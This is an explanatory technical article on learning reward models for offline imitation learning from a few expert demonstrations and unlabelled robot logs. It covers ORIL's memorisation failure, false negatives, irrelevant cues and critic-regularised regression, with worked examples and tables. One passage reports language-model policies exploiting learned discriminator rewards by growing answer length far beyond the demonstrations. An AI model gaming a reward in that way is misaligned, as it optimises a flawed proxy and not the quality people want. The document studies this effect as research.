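# Learning a Reward Model from a Few Expert Demonstrations and Unlabelled Logs: Overfitting to Expert States and Its Remedies

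## What is the task, and what does each step of it do?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller using a reward, a number that measures how well the controller is doing. Imitation learning uses no reward and instead trains the controller on recordings of somebody who does the task well. Some methods fall between the two and are meant for people who have a few good recordings, a large store of other recordings of unknown quality, and no rewards for any of them. These methods train a neural network to distinguish the good recordings from the rest, use its output as the missing reward, and then train a controller on the whole store without running the robot again. The network is their weak point because, with few good recordings to learn from, it can end up recognising only those recordings.

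Take a robot arm that has to put an object into a box. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, set up this task in simulation with a Kinova Jaco arm, which has six joints in the arm and three in the hand. Twenty times a second the controller receives a *state*: the readings of the joints and two small camera images, one of the whole scene and one from the hand. It answers with an *action*, a velocity for each of the nine joints. An *episode* is one attempt at the task and lasts 400 steps, or twenty seconds. The *reward* at each step is 1 if the object is where it should be and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action (more exactly, into a probability for each possible action), and here it is a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

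J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. An arm that gets the object into the box at step 100 earns more than one that manages it at step 300.

In a simulator, the program can compute the reward automatically because it tracks the object's position. On a physical robot, someone has to build a success detector or watch the recordings and label them. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, describe the same problem in other fields, where data is easy to collect but expensive to evaluate, as when people rate a language model's answers or a laboratory tests candidate drugs. Robot logs also come from mixed sources. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning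 from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, list human operators, scripted policies and other learning agents on the same robot as possible sources. Some of those episodes may be attempts at a different task, in which case even a reward recorded at the time would be for the wrong task.

The *unlabelled logs* consist of such episodes, which have no rewards and are of mixed and unknown quality. The few episodes known to show the task done well form the *demonstration set*.

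### Why copying the demonstrations is not enough

The simplest use of a demonstration set is *behaviour cloning*. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the right answer. Training minimises

E[ −log π(a | s) ]

over the recorded pairs of state s and action a, so the policy learns to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. No reward enters anywhere.

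Supervised learning assumes that new examples are drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that running a control policy breaks this assumption, because each action changes what the policy will see next. Suppose the hand closes slightly to one side of the object. If no demonstrator made that mistake, the demonstrations don't include the state that follows it or the action that would correct it. The policy's output there is close to a guess, and a poor guess leads to a state still further from the training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also uses the example of a misaligned grasp, and warns that a low error on the recorded actions does not guarantee success once the robot is moving.

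How fast the errors grow depends on the kind of task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that the damage grows at most with the square of the episode's length when states and actions are discrete. The paper also cites results from the same year indicating that errors can compound exponentially in continuous control, which includes robot arms, and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this.

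More demonstrations help because they cover more states. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that cloning performed satisfactorily on four simulated walking and running robots once it had enough data, but never got above 60% of the expert's performance on a simulated humanoid. Demonstrations are scarce here, though, while logs are plentiful. Cloning the logs as well would cover many more states, but it would also copy the failures in them, and Wang and colleagues expect cloning to fail when too large a fraction of the data is poor. Using the logs therefore requires a way to tell which parts to copy.

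### The three steps of ORIL

Żołna and colleagues proposed Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL) to make that distinction without any human labelling beyond the demonstrations themselves.

The first step trains a *reward model*, a network that maps a state to a number between 0 and 1. Training draws states at random from the demonstration set and the logs, and pushes the output towards 1 for demonstration states and towards 0 for logged states. The network's input does not include actions, and its training data does not mark which logged episodes succeeded. The method relies on the network to generalise. If the arm holds the object above the box in many demonstration states, a similar logged state should also get a high number, even though training pushed logged states as a group towards 0.

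The second step runs the reward model over every state in both sets and stores the output as that state's reward. The data now has the form that reinforcement learning needs, with a state, an action, a reward and a next state at every time step.

In the third step, an algorithm for *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed store of data with no new interaction, trains a policy on all the data. The logs therefore serve first as examples for the reward model to contrast with the demonstrations, and then as most of the policy's training data. Żołna and colleagues updated all the networks at the same time rather than in three steps, but they report that training the reward model first and labelling the data afterwards gives similar performance. Their policies beat behaviour cloning on all four of their robot-arm tasks.

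### The debt to GAIL, and the difference

Using a classifier as a reward was not new in 2020. The reward model descends from the discriminator of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon had published four years earlier. GAIL goes round a loop. It runs the current policy in the environment to collect fresh episodes, adjusts the discriminator to separate the state–action pairs in those episodes from the expert's, adjusts the policy to make that separation harder, and starts again. In symbols, updates to the discriminator D raise the quantity

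E[ log D(s, a) ] over the policy's behaviour + E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] over the expert's behaviour,

and updates to the policy lower it. D thus moves towards 1 on the policy's own behaviour and towards 0 on the expert's, the reverse of ORIL's labels, and log D acts as a cost that the policy tries to keep down. If the policy comes to behave just like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than answer one half everywhere.

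ORIL keeps GAIL's classifier but drops the actions from its input. GAIL collects new episodes throughout training, a loop that ORIL removes entirely. This avoids a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon concede that GAIL needed about as much interaction as it took to train their expert policies from true rewards, which is tolerable in a simulator but often not on a physical robot.

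Collecting new episodes lets GAIL correct its discriminator's mistakes. If the discriminator wrongly favours some useless behaviour, the policy drifts towards that behaviour, the next batch of episodes is full of it, and the next update marks it as unlike the expert. With a fixed dataset, the reward model's errors go into the labels and stay there. GAIL also compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's current attempts, whereas ORIL compares it with a fixed mixture that may already contain successes.

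### Training the policy with critic-regularised regression

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a *critic*, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward that follows action a in state s. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next recorded state and a′ is an action that the current policy would take there. In a fixed dataset, a′ may be an action that nobody ever took. The critic's estimate for it is then extrapolation, and a policy that favours high estimates will favour the ones that are too high. With a robot at hand, the policy would try the action and the critic would learn better. Offline, the error stays, and it spreads to earlier states through the same update rule. Żołna and colleagues ran into a failure of this general kind when they applied a version of GAIL to their fixed data with a standard actor–critic algorithm: the returns were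 close to zero.

The algorithm they used instead is critic-regularised regression (CRR), from Wang and colleagues. CRR trains the policy only by having it copy actions from the data, and uses the critic to choose which ones. In the simplest version, the policy minimises

E[ −log π(a | s) · 1{ Q(s, a) > Q(s, a_π) } ],

where a is the logged action, a_π is an action drawn from the policy itself, and the last factor is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. Without that factor, this is the behaviour cloning loss. With it, the policy copies a logged action only when the critic rates it above the policy's own. If the critic gives the logged action 0.6 and the policy's action 0.4, the pair counts; if the logged action gets 0.3, it drops out. The comparison happens at every single step, so a failed episode need not be a total loss. An arm that picks up the object neatly and then drops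 it can still contribute its first few seconds.

Wang and colleagues use a small example to explain why the filter relies on a critic rather than on the rewards that followed each action. One lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a second always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the logged pulls are on the first lever. A method that weights each pull by its own reward favours the first lever because the logs contain so many lucky pulls of it. An accurate critic estimates each lever's average reward, so using one favours the second.

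Wang and colleagues also tested a softer version of the yes-or-no filter that weights each logged action by the exponential of its estimated advantage over the policy's own actions. The yes-or-no filter tended to do better on easy tasks, while the softer version did better on some hard ones, such as making a simulated humanoid run. On that task the yes-or-no filter kept only 10 to 12% of the logged actions, perhaps too few to learn from. As the policy improves, fewer logged actions should be better than its own, yet the share that passed the filter rose. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the critic overestimating actions in the data, so a bad critic can affect CRR even when the rewards are right. In ORIL, the r in the critic's update is the reward model's output for the next state, so everything the critic learns about the task comes through the reward model.

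### How much data, and where it came from

Żołna and colleagues built their task from existing datasets with known rewards, without recording any new demonstrations. They used the rewards to find the good episodes, moved a random few of these into the demonstration set, and left everything else as logs. They then removed the rewards.

The robot arm data has 8,000 episodes for each of four tasks. It was prepared as in the CRR work, where the data came from agents that had trained with human demonstrations. The researchers counted an episode as successful if at least half of its steps had a reward of 1, which was true of about a quarter of the episodes. Each successful episode then had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration. The other nine tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and mechanisms. In these tasks, the state is a list of joint angles and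 velocities, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Their rewards are graded, so the researchers took the top 20% of episodes by total reward and gave each a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a demonstration.

| Task | Episodes in total | Demonstrations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: Box | 8,000 | 161 | 2.0% |
| Robot arm: Insertion | 8,000 | 189 | 2.4% |
| Robot arm: Slide | 8,000 | 189 | 2.4% |
| Robot arm: Stack Banana | 8,000 | 298 | 3.7% |
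| Cartpole Swingup | 40 | 2 | 5.0% |
| Cheetah Run | 300 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Finger Turn Hard | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Fish Swim | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Humanoid Run | 3,000 | 53 | 1.8% |
| Manipulator Insert Ball | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% |
| Manipulator Insert Peg | 1,500 | 23 | 1.5% |
| Walker Stand | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Walker Walk | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |

The shares are similar across the table, but the absolute numbers differ, and they matter more for a reward model. On Cheetah Run, the model has to learn what good running looks like from three episodes, or 3,000 states, while the logs contain 297,000. Neighbouring states within an episode are nearly identical, so those 3,000 states contain less information than their number suggests. Fish Swim has only one demonstration.

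Building the sets this way has two side effects. Most of the good episodes stay in the logs (on average fifteen successes in sixteen for the arm), so the reward model trains against a lot of behaviour that deserves a high reward. The demonstrations also come from the same agents, in the same simulated scenes, as the logs. In practice, as Żołna and colleagues note, an expert would supply the demonstrations and the logs would come from the robot's past. A different operator or different lighting would then give the reward model more ways to tell the two sets apart that have nothing to do with the task, so the experiments are easier in this respect than work in a real laboratory would be.

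Later work often uses other data. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which anyone can score the resulting policy. Its tasks include walking robots, mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen. The data come from partly trained policies, human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and mixtures of these.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests a method with the same outline as ORIL on D4RL. The method starts from one expert episode, with states but no actions, and a store of logs without rewards. For the walking robots, the logs hold about a million steps of poor or middling behaviour, and some settings also include 30 or 200 unmarked expert episodes. The method computes a reward for every logged state and passes the labelled logs to a standard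 offline algorithm. It bases the reward on a measure of distance to the expert episode, where ORIL uses a classifier. Qu and colleagues made that change because they consider rewards from classifiers such as ORIL's notoriously unstable, although their main comparison does not include ORIL as a baseline.

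## How can a reward model fit the demonstrations perfectly and learn nothing useful?

ORIL trains its reward model by minimising a cross-entropy loss. With unlimited data, the model that minimises this loss must give a good logged state the same reward as an identical demonstration state. But when the sample is finite, a model can reach a lower loss by recognising the individual demonstration states and giving a reward of 0 to everything else.

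### The loss and its minimum with unlimited data

Write R(s) for the reward model's output in state s. Training minimises

L(R) = E[ −log R(s) ] over demonstration states + E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over logged states,

where log is the natural logarithm. A demonstration state costs 0.11 if the model gives it 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1. For a logged state the two costs swap. Each expectation is an average, so the two sets count equally whatever their size. In Cheetah Run, the simulated running task with 3 demonstrations and 297 logged episodes, one demonstration state therefore weighs as much as 99 logged states.

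*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) describes this as classification with synthetic labels. Each logged state is labelled 0 because it came from the logs, without anyone judging it bad. The method therefore depends on a state's source being a usable stand-in for its quality.

To find the minimum, let p_E(s) be the density of state s in the demonstrations, meaning roughly how often the demonstrations pass close to s, and let p_U(s) be its density in the logs. With unlimited data the loss is the integral over all states of

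−p_E(s) log R(s) − p_U(s) log(1 − R(s)).

If the network can represent any function, it can set R(s) separately at each state, so each state has its own small minimisation problem. The derivative with respect to R(s) is −p_E(s)/R(s) + p_U(s)/(1 − R(s)). Setting it to zero gives p_E(s)(1 − R(s)) = p_U(s) R(s), and hence

R(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_U(s)).

The expression curves upwards in R(s), so this is a minimum. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the same formula for a discriminator that distinguishes human text from machine text, and credit it to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced generative adversarial networks. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) estimates the two densities by clustering the states in each set, then uses the ratio as an explicit training target.

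A state three times as common in the demonstrations as in the logs gets a reward of 0.75. One equally common in both gets 0.5, and one that never appears in the demonstrations gets 0. The reward therefore measures how common a state is in the demonstrations relative to the logs, not the probability of success.

### The minimum on a finite sample

In practice, training replaces the two expectations with averages over the recorded states. If exactly the same state appears in both sets, the network must give both copies the same output, and the ratio above still applies, with counts in place of densities. But joint angles and velocities are real numbers, so two episodes almost never contain exactly the same state.

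Suppose the two sets share no state. Each R(s) then appears in only one of the two averages. For a demonstration state, −log R(s) falls to 0 as R(s) approaches 1, and for a logged state, −log(1 − R(s)) falls to 0 as R(s) approaches 0. The loss therefore reaches its minimum of 0 only if R gives 1 to every demonstration state and 0 to every logged state. (A real network's output stays strictly between 0 and 1, so training can bring the loss close to 0 but never all the way.) Żołna and colleagues give this solution as the minimum of the loss without stating that the sets must share no state, but a single shared state would make a loss of 0 impossible.

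These values are the *flat reward*, which is 1 for every demonstration state and 0 for every logged state, and they can be assigned without training a network. ORIL uses the reward model to label the same logs that were used in reward training, and a training loss of 0 fixes all of those labels at 0. Neural networks with a training loss near zero often do well on new data, but that would not change the labels on these logs.

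With few demonstrations, a network can fit them perfectly and learn nothing useful through *memorisation*. It recognises the particular training states but transfers nothing to similar ones. Żołna and colleagues warn that when the demonstration set is very small, a reward model can get a perfect score by memorising the expert states and giving 0 to all others.

### Cheetah Run in numbers

The Cheetah Run data shows how much a network gains by memorising. The best 60 of its 300 episodes (20%) count as good. Three of these are used as demonstrations, which leaves 57 good episodes among the 297 in the logs, or 19.2%.

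Two assumptions turn these counts into densities. The good logs visit the same states as the demonstrations and in the same proportions, though never exactly the same point twice. The bad logs never visit that region at all. Within it, p_U(s) is then 57/297 of p_E(s), and the ideal output is

R(s) = 1 / (1 + 57/297) = 297/354 ≈ 0.84.

Outside the states the expert visits, p_E(s) is zero and so is the ideal output. The demonstration states contribute −log 0.839 = 0.176 to the loss. The good logs contribute (57/297) × −log(1 − 0.839) = 0.192 × 1.826 = 0.350. The bad logs contribute nothing, so the total is about 0.53.

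The memorising model outputs 1 for 3,000 demonstration states and 0 for 57,000 logged states that are just as good. Its loss is 0, so it is better than the ideal model by the only measure that training uses. It also has higher accuracy. With a cut-off at one half, the ideal model classifies every good logged state as a demonstration, which counts as an error on 19% of the logged states, while the memorising model makes no errors.

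The memorising model does worse than the ideal model on new data. If it assigns 0.001 to the states of a new, equally good demonstration, its average loss on them is 6.9, compared with 0.18 for the ideal model. A *held-out demonstration*, one not used to train the reward model, can therefore reveal memorisation that doesn't show up in the training loss.

In a small region where demonstration states and good logged states lie mixed together, each training update pushes the network's output up at the demonstration states and down at the logged ones. While the network cannot distinguish the two groups, the pushes balance at an output of 0.84, where the upward push is proportional to 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 and the downward push to 0.192 × 0.84, which is also 0.16. Once the network picks up a difference between the groups, whatever it is, it can raise its output for one while lowering it for the other,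 and the loss starts to fall below 0.53.

The whole gap between 0.53 and 0 comes from the good episodes in the logs. The same calculation for other shares of good logs gives these values:

| Good episodes in the logs | Ideal reward in good states | Loss of the ideal model | Loss of the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 19% (Cheetah Run) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0 |
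| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 |

If every log were a failure, a model that had learned the task could reach a loss of 0, and memorising the demonstrations would not lower it further. The more good behaviour the logs contain, the more a network can reduce its loss by memorising the demonstrations. This is a problem because a policy could learn most from logs with a lot of good behaviour.

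Neither assumption is quite true. Żołna and colleagues picked the three demonstrations at random from the 60 good episodes, so the good logs should resemble them on average, but three episodes may miss some ways of running well. The assumption about bad logs is weaker. The 61st-best episode counts as bad but probably runs much like the 60th. If the 240 bad logs spent a fifth of their steps in the demonstrations' region, p_U(s) would rise to (57 + 48)/297 of p_E(s), and the ideal output would drop to 0.74. The memorising model would still reach 0, because its score depends only on the two sets sharing no states.

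### Why separation is easy, above all with images

A low point in the loss matters only if training can reach it. Żołna and colleagues gave the reward model the same architecture as the critic, apart from the final layers, so a network large enough to estimate future rewards only has to sort states into two groups.

Images make it easier to separate the demonstrations from the other episodes. The robot arm's two camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels in colour, contain 24,576 values in total. With one such pair from each of the 8,000 episodes of the Box task, finding a weighted sum of the pixel values that equals 1 for the 161 demonstrations and 0 for the other 7,839 episodes means solving 8,000 equations with 24,576 unknown weights. A solution exists as long as no pair is a weighted sum of the others. Under the same condition, a solution would exist for any choice of 161 episodes, so finding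 one requires no knowledge of the task.

Frames from one fixed scene share most of their pixels, so the condition may not hold exactly, but an image network can compute far more than weighted sums. Images also contain details that last for a whole episode, such as the position of an object that the arm never touches. A network that picks up such a detail can use it to recognise all 400 states of the episode, so it has to memorise only 161 episodes instead of 64,400 separate states.

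Joint angles and velocities give a network fewer incidental details to memorise than images do. There is no background, the inputs are few, and running is repetitive, so good episodes repeatedly pass through similar states. To memorise the three Cheetah Run demonstrations, a network has to learn a narrow region around each trajectory that excludes nearby states from good logged episodes. This is harder than detecting a shadow in an image, but the network only has to enclose the states from three demonstrations.

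There is some direct evidence that a discriminator can quickly learn to tell a policy's states from expert ones, even without images. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated humanoid learned to walk from 74 clips of recorded motion using AMP (adversarial motion priors), a method of the GAIL family. After a period of normal training, the researchers stopped updating the policy and retrained only the discriminator, which very soon separated the policy's states from the recorded ones almost perfectly. They take this to mean that the two sets of states do not overlap even after long training. However, the training loss would also fall if the discriminator had memorised the states, so the test shows that separation is easy but not what the network used to achieve it. The researchers also suggest that in normal training the constant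 supply of new episodes may keep the discriminator from getting this far. The logs in ORIL never change, so its reward model is much more like the discriminator retrained against the fixed policy.

### Four errors that need different remedies

**Memorisation** is the error that more demonstrations reduce most clearly. Each new demonstration adds states scattered among the good logs, and the network has to output 1 for all of them. Separating each of these states from the surrounding logs requires an increasingly complex function, while a function that is high across the whole region remains simple. No formula gives the number of demonstrations at which the network starts to favour the simpler function. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* reports only that early discriminator training is unstable to a degree that depends on the number and distribution of demonstrations.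 Variety probably matters as much as the count, since ten near-copies of one episode add few new states.

**False negatives** are good states in the logs that training treats as bad. More demonstrations of the same kind, or more logs from the same sources, leave their share unchanged. In the Cheetah Run calculation, they lower the ideal reward for good states from 1 to 0.84, but every good state still scores higher than every bad one. This is harmless only if the good logs match the demonstrations in style. Suppose there are two equally good ways of running, and the demonstrations use the first in 90% of their states while the good logs use each half the time. The ideal model then gives 0.90 to the first way and 0.51 to the second, even with unlimited data. With no good episodes in the logs, both would get 1. The positive-unlabelled correction changes the loss to address this error.

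False negatives can seriously impair imitation learning in practice. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured their effect on GAIL, using an agent that follows written instructions in a small grid world. As the agent improved, more of its successful episodes entered the discriminator's training data as bad examples, and plain GAIL failed to solve any of the four tasks. When the researchers removed the successful episodes from the bad examples, using the true reward, which GAIL does not normally have, the agent needed at most a tenth as much experience.

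The same paper explains how false negatives lead to overfitting. Once the agent is perfect, its behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's, and the discriminator can lower its loss only by fitting accidental features of the demonstrations. GAIL reaches this point gradually as the agent improves, whereas in the Cheetah Run logs 19% of the episodes are good from the first update. False negatives therefore encourage memorisation, and a small demonstration set makes it easy.

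**Irrelevant cues** are real, repeatable differences between the two sets that have nothing to do with the task, such as the lighting or an operator's habits. With these cues, the formula for unlimited data itself gives a bad reward. If every demonstration was filmed under one lamp and every log under another, p_U(s) is zero at every demonstration state and p_E(s) is zero at every logged state, so the ideal reward is the flat reward even without memorisation. If one log in ten was filmed under the demonstrations' lamp, independently of its quality, the ideal model gives 0.98 to the good states in that tenth and 0 to all the other good states.

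More demonstrations under the same lamp would not change these numbers, but varying the lighting across demonstrations or hiding it from the network would. A held-out demonstration may not reveal the problem, because it shares the lamp and so also gets a high reward. This makes reliance on an irrelevant cue harder to detect with held-out demonstrations than memorisation is.

Cues of this kind can also be non-visual. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game in which a peg strikes a ball, reports a possible case. Expert actions had a scale of about ±0.2 metres per second, compared with ±1.0 for the learner, so the discriminator may have separated them by the size of the actions alone. But when the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had also learned something relevant. The learner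 still played poorly. ORIL's reward model does not take actions as input, but it does take joint velocities, which carry much of the same information.

Work on language models has measured the effects of false negatives and irrelevant cues in a similar setting. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models to separate expert solutions to school mathematics problems from a language model's own solutions. When they labelled every expert solution good and every model solution bad, the reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18. Labelling a model's solution good whenever its final answer matched the expert's raised the correlation to 0.47, and raised the chance that a correct solution would outrank an incorrect one from 62% to 77%. Adding deliberately corrupted expert solutions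 as bad examples brought the correlation to 0.54 and cut the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a discriminator too simple to memorise its 4,000 demonstrations. Its inputs were eight features of each answer, with their squares and products, but it still learned to favour length. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the answers of a policy trained against the frozen reward grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By then the reward ranked a demonstration above one of the policy's answers in under 8% of held-out comparisons. Refitting the discriminator to the policy's new answers kept them near 648 tokens, but this correction is not possible with a fixed store of logs. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*,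 also found that answers grew far too long after about 300 training steps against a frozen discriminator. These results show that a reward model can separate two sources well and still be a poor judge of quality, although none of them shows memorisation of a tiny demonstration set.

**Demonstration states before any success** are also mislabelled, but in the other term of the loss. Every state in a successful episode gets a label of 1, even those in which the arm has not yet touched anything. Konyushkova and colleagues worked with arm data in which an episode stops 20 steps after the arm solves the task. If the arm solves it at step 200, the demonstration has 220 states, and 200 of them, or 91%, get a label of 1 although their true reward is 0. The ORIL arm data is less extreme, since at least half of the steps in each demonstration had a reward of 1.

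Whether a model should reward the earlier states of a demonstration depends on what the reward is for. Holding the object above the box is progress, so rewarding it may help the policy. But every episode, successful or not, starts with an empty hand, which is no progress. A memorising model gives 1 to the opening states of its demonstrations. More demonstrations help only up to a point, because even with unlimited data, a state that is equally common in the demonstrations and the logs gets 0.5, or less if failed episodes spend longer there. Lowering the reward for these opening states to 0, as it should be, requires different labels. Konyushkova and colleagues try this by labelling every demonstration 0 up to a chosen time and 1 after it.

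Żołna and colleagues point out that nothing relevant to the task has happened in the first ten observations of an episode, so a reward model should give the demonstrations and the unlabelled logs the same average reward there. If it gives the demonstrations a higher average, it is using either an irrelevant cue or memorised details.

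## Does a memorised reward ruin the policy trained on it?

A memorised reward can ruin the policy trained on it, but does not always. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained with the rewards that a model would give after completely memorising its training data earned between 7% and 81% less return than policies trained with the true rewards. The size of the loss depends on whether the critic still connects good logged behaviour with the demonstrations, and on what the logs contain.

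### From a zero reward to an action

Under the flat reward, r in the critic's update is always 1 in a demonstration, so with γ = 0.99 the values there rise towards 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In a logged episode r is always 0, so Q(s, a) can be high only if the critic's estimate at the next step is high.

Suppose first that the critic is a lookup table with a separate entry, starting at 0, for every state and action. No logged episode passes through exactly the same state as a demonstration, so the entries for logged actions stay at 0. CRR's yes-or-no filter copies a logged action only if its entry is higher than that of the policy's own action. Both entries are 0, so CRR copies no logged actions. It still copies the demonstrators' actions, whose entries are near 100, so it reduces to behaviour cloning on the demonstration set. The softer version of CRR gives every logged action the same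 weight, so it clones the failures along with the successes.

A real critic is a network that gives similar estimates for similar inputs, which can partly make up for a memorised reward. If a logged episode reaches a state that resembles one in a demonstration, the estimate there may be close to 100. Ten steps earlier it would be about 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90, while an action that leads elsewhere would still have an estimate near 0. The filter can then select the useful action even though every reward in that episode is 0.

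The Cheetah Run data shows how weak this signal is. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish the 3 demonstrations from the 57 equally good episodes in the logs, the bad episodes never visit the same region, and training draws all recorded steps equally often. In the good region, one record in twenty then has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.05. Everywhere else the average is 0. This order is right, and the yes-or-no filter depends only on the order, because dividing every reward by 20 doesn't change which of two actions ranks higher. But the individual rewards in the good region have a standard deviation of 0.22, more than four times their average. All steps of an episode share one label, so the critic has only 60 independent labels there to average out this scatter. A reward model that had learned the task would give about 0.84 to all these states.

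The critic can also generalise wrongly. Training pulls its estimate for a logged action towards the update target, which is often close to 0. The policy's own action in the same state may not be in the data, so its estimate comes from the most similar data, which may be a demonstration with values near 100. The critic then rates an untried action above a good logged one, and CRR drops the logged one. Żołna and colleagues note that flat rewards had already worked for SQIL, but SQIL is an online method and can correct such an estimate by trying the action.

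### Testing the flat reward on a robot arm

Żołna and colleagues trained CRR directly on the flat reward, which they treat as a stand-in for a fully overfitted reward model. They compared it with CRR trained on the true rewards, CRR trained on a reward model with only general-purpose regularisation (altered input images, and half of the logs held out of reward training), and two forms of behaviour cloning. The return counts the steps at which the task is solved, up to 400. Each figure averages three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 13.

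| Task | Cloning the demonstrations | Cloning all data | Flat reward | Regularised reward model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 158 | 302 | 303 | 325 |
| Insertion | 139 | 146 | 100 | 241 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 103 | 58 | 173 | 312 |
| Stack Banana | 129 | 210 | 208 | 232 | 300 |

On Insertion and Slide, the policy trained on the flat reward scored well below both forms of cloning, which use no reward. A reward that was merely uninformative should have produced results near those of cloning, so the critic must have steered the policy away from useful actions. Inflated estimates for untried actions would have this effect, although the experiment does not isolate the cause. The Stack Banana result is consistent with a merely uninformative reward. The policy scored 208 there, against 210 for cloning all the data, which is about what one would expect from a filter that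 accepts logged actions more or less at random.

The Box result remains unexplained. The flat reward did as well as the regularised reward model and came within 23 points of the true reward. Good data alone doesn't explain this, because cloning reached only 180 at best. Perhaps demonstrations and successful logs look so alike on this task that the critic spreads value from one to the other, but nobody has tested this on the Box data.

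Konyushkova and colleagues repeated the test on data generated by the same procedure, with their own selection of 181 to 206 demonstrations for these three tasks and with episodes that stopped soon after success. The flat reward again worked well on Box and did worse than cloning on Insertion and Slide. The two papers share several authors, so this is only a narrow replication.

The comparison includes no reward model trained without regularisation, so it shows how much complete memorisation harms the policy but not how close an ordinary network would come to memorising completely. It also covers only tasks with 161 to 298 demonstrations. Memorisation is more likely on the Control Suite tasks, which have between 1 and 53, but Żołna and colleagues' main comparison there is only between ORIL and cloning. On Slide, even the policy trained with the regularised model got little more than half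 the return of the one trained with the true reward and did no better than cloning the demonstrations, so avoiding complete memorisation is not enough to make a reward model useful.

### The same reward with a different policy learner

The harm from a bad reward also depends on how the policy uses the critic. Konyushkova and colleagues compared CRR with D4PG, an actor–critic algorithm that trains the policy to output the action the critic rates highest, even if no one ever took it. With the true rewards, D4PG's scores were reasonable on two arm tasks and above zero on the other two. With a learned reward model, it learned nothing useful on any of the four, while CRR still did reasonably well on all of them.

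Their tentative explanation is that the rewards affect CRR only through the critic, while the policy still copies recorded actions. D4PG has no such limit, so it can choose an action far outside the data if the critic overestimates that action's value. Żołna and colleagues used D4PG in the offline GAIL experiments that gave near-zero returns.

This is a reason to prefer CRR when the reward is doubtful, but the comparison probably overstates the difference. D4PG was already weaker with true rewards, so the learned reward does not account for the whole gap. CRR's tolerance of poor rewards also has limits, since its return on Slide was only 58 with the flat reward.

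### Labelling the logs zero on purpose

There is a serious argument that labelling the logs with zero reward is often harmless. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from a small dataset with true rewards and a large one without. They give every step in the large dataset the lowest possible reward, which they set to 0, and run offline reinforcement learning on both datasets together. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), trains no reward model.

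Their theoretical result is a lower bound on the return of the learned policy π, which holds with high probability:

J(π) ≥ J(π_data) − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement.

Here π_data is the average behaviour in the combined data. Policy improvement is what offline learning gains over that behaviour, judged by the recorded data. Sampling error comes from having few records, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of records in each state. Reward bias is the price of the false zeros:

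reward bias = Σ [ d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a) ] · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions, d_data and d_π are how often the data and the learned policy visit each pair, r is the true reward, and f is the fraction of a pair's records that have their true reward. If the true reward is 1 and one record in twenty has it, f is 0.05, the critic sees an average reward of 0.05, and the error is 0.95. This is the same dilution as in the Cheetah Run example.

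The size of this error matters less than the bracket in front of it. If the learned policy visits a good pair less often than the pair appears in the data, the bracket is positive and the false zero harms the policy. If the policy visits the pair more often, the term becomes negative and helps the policy. False zeros therefore do harm only to the extent that they drive the policy away from good behaviour.

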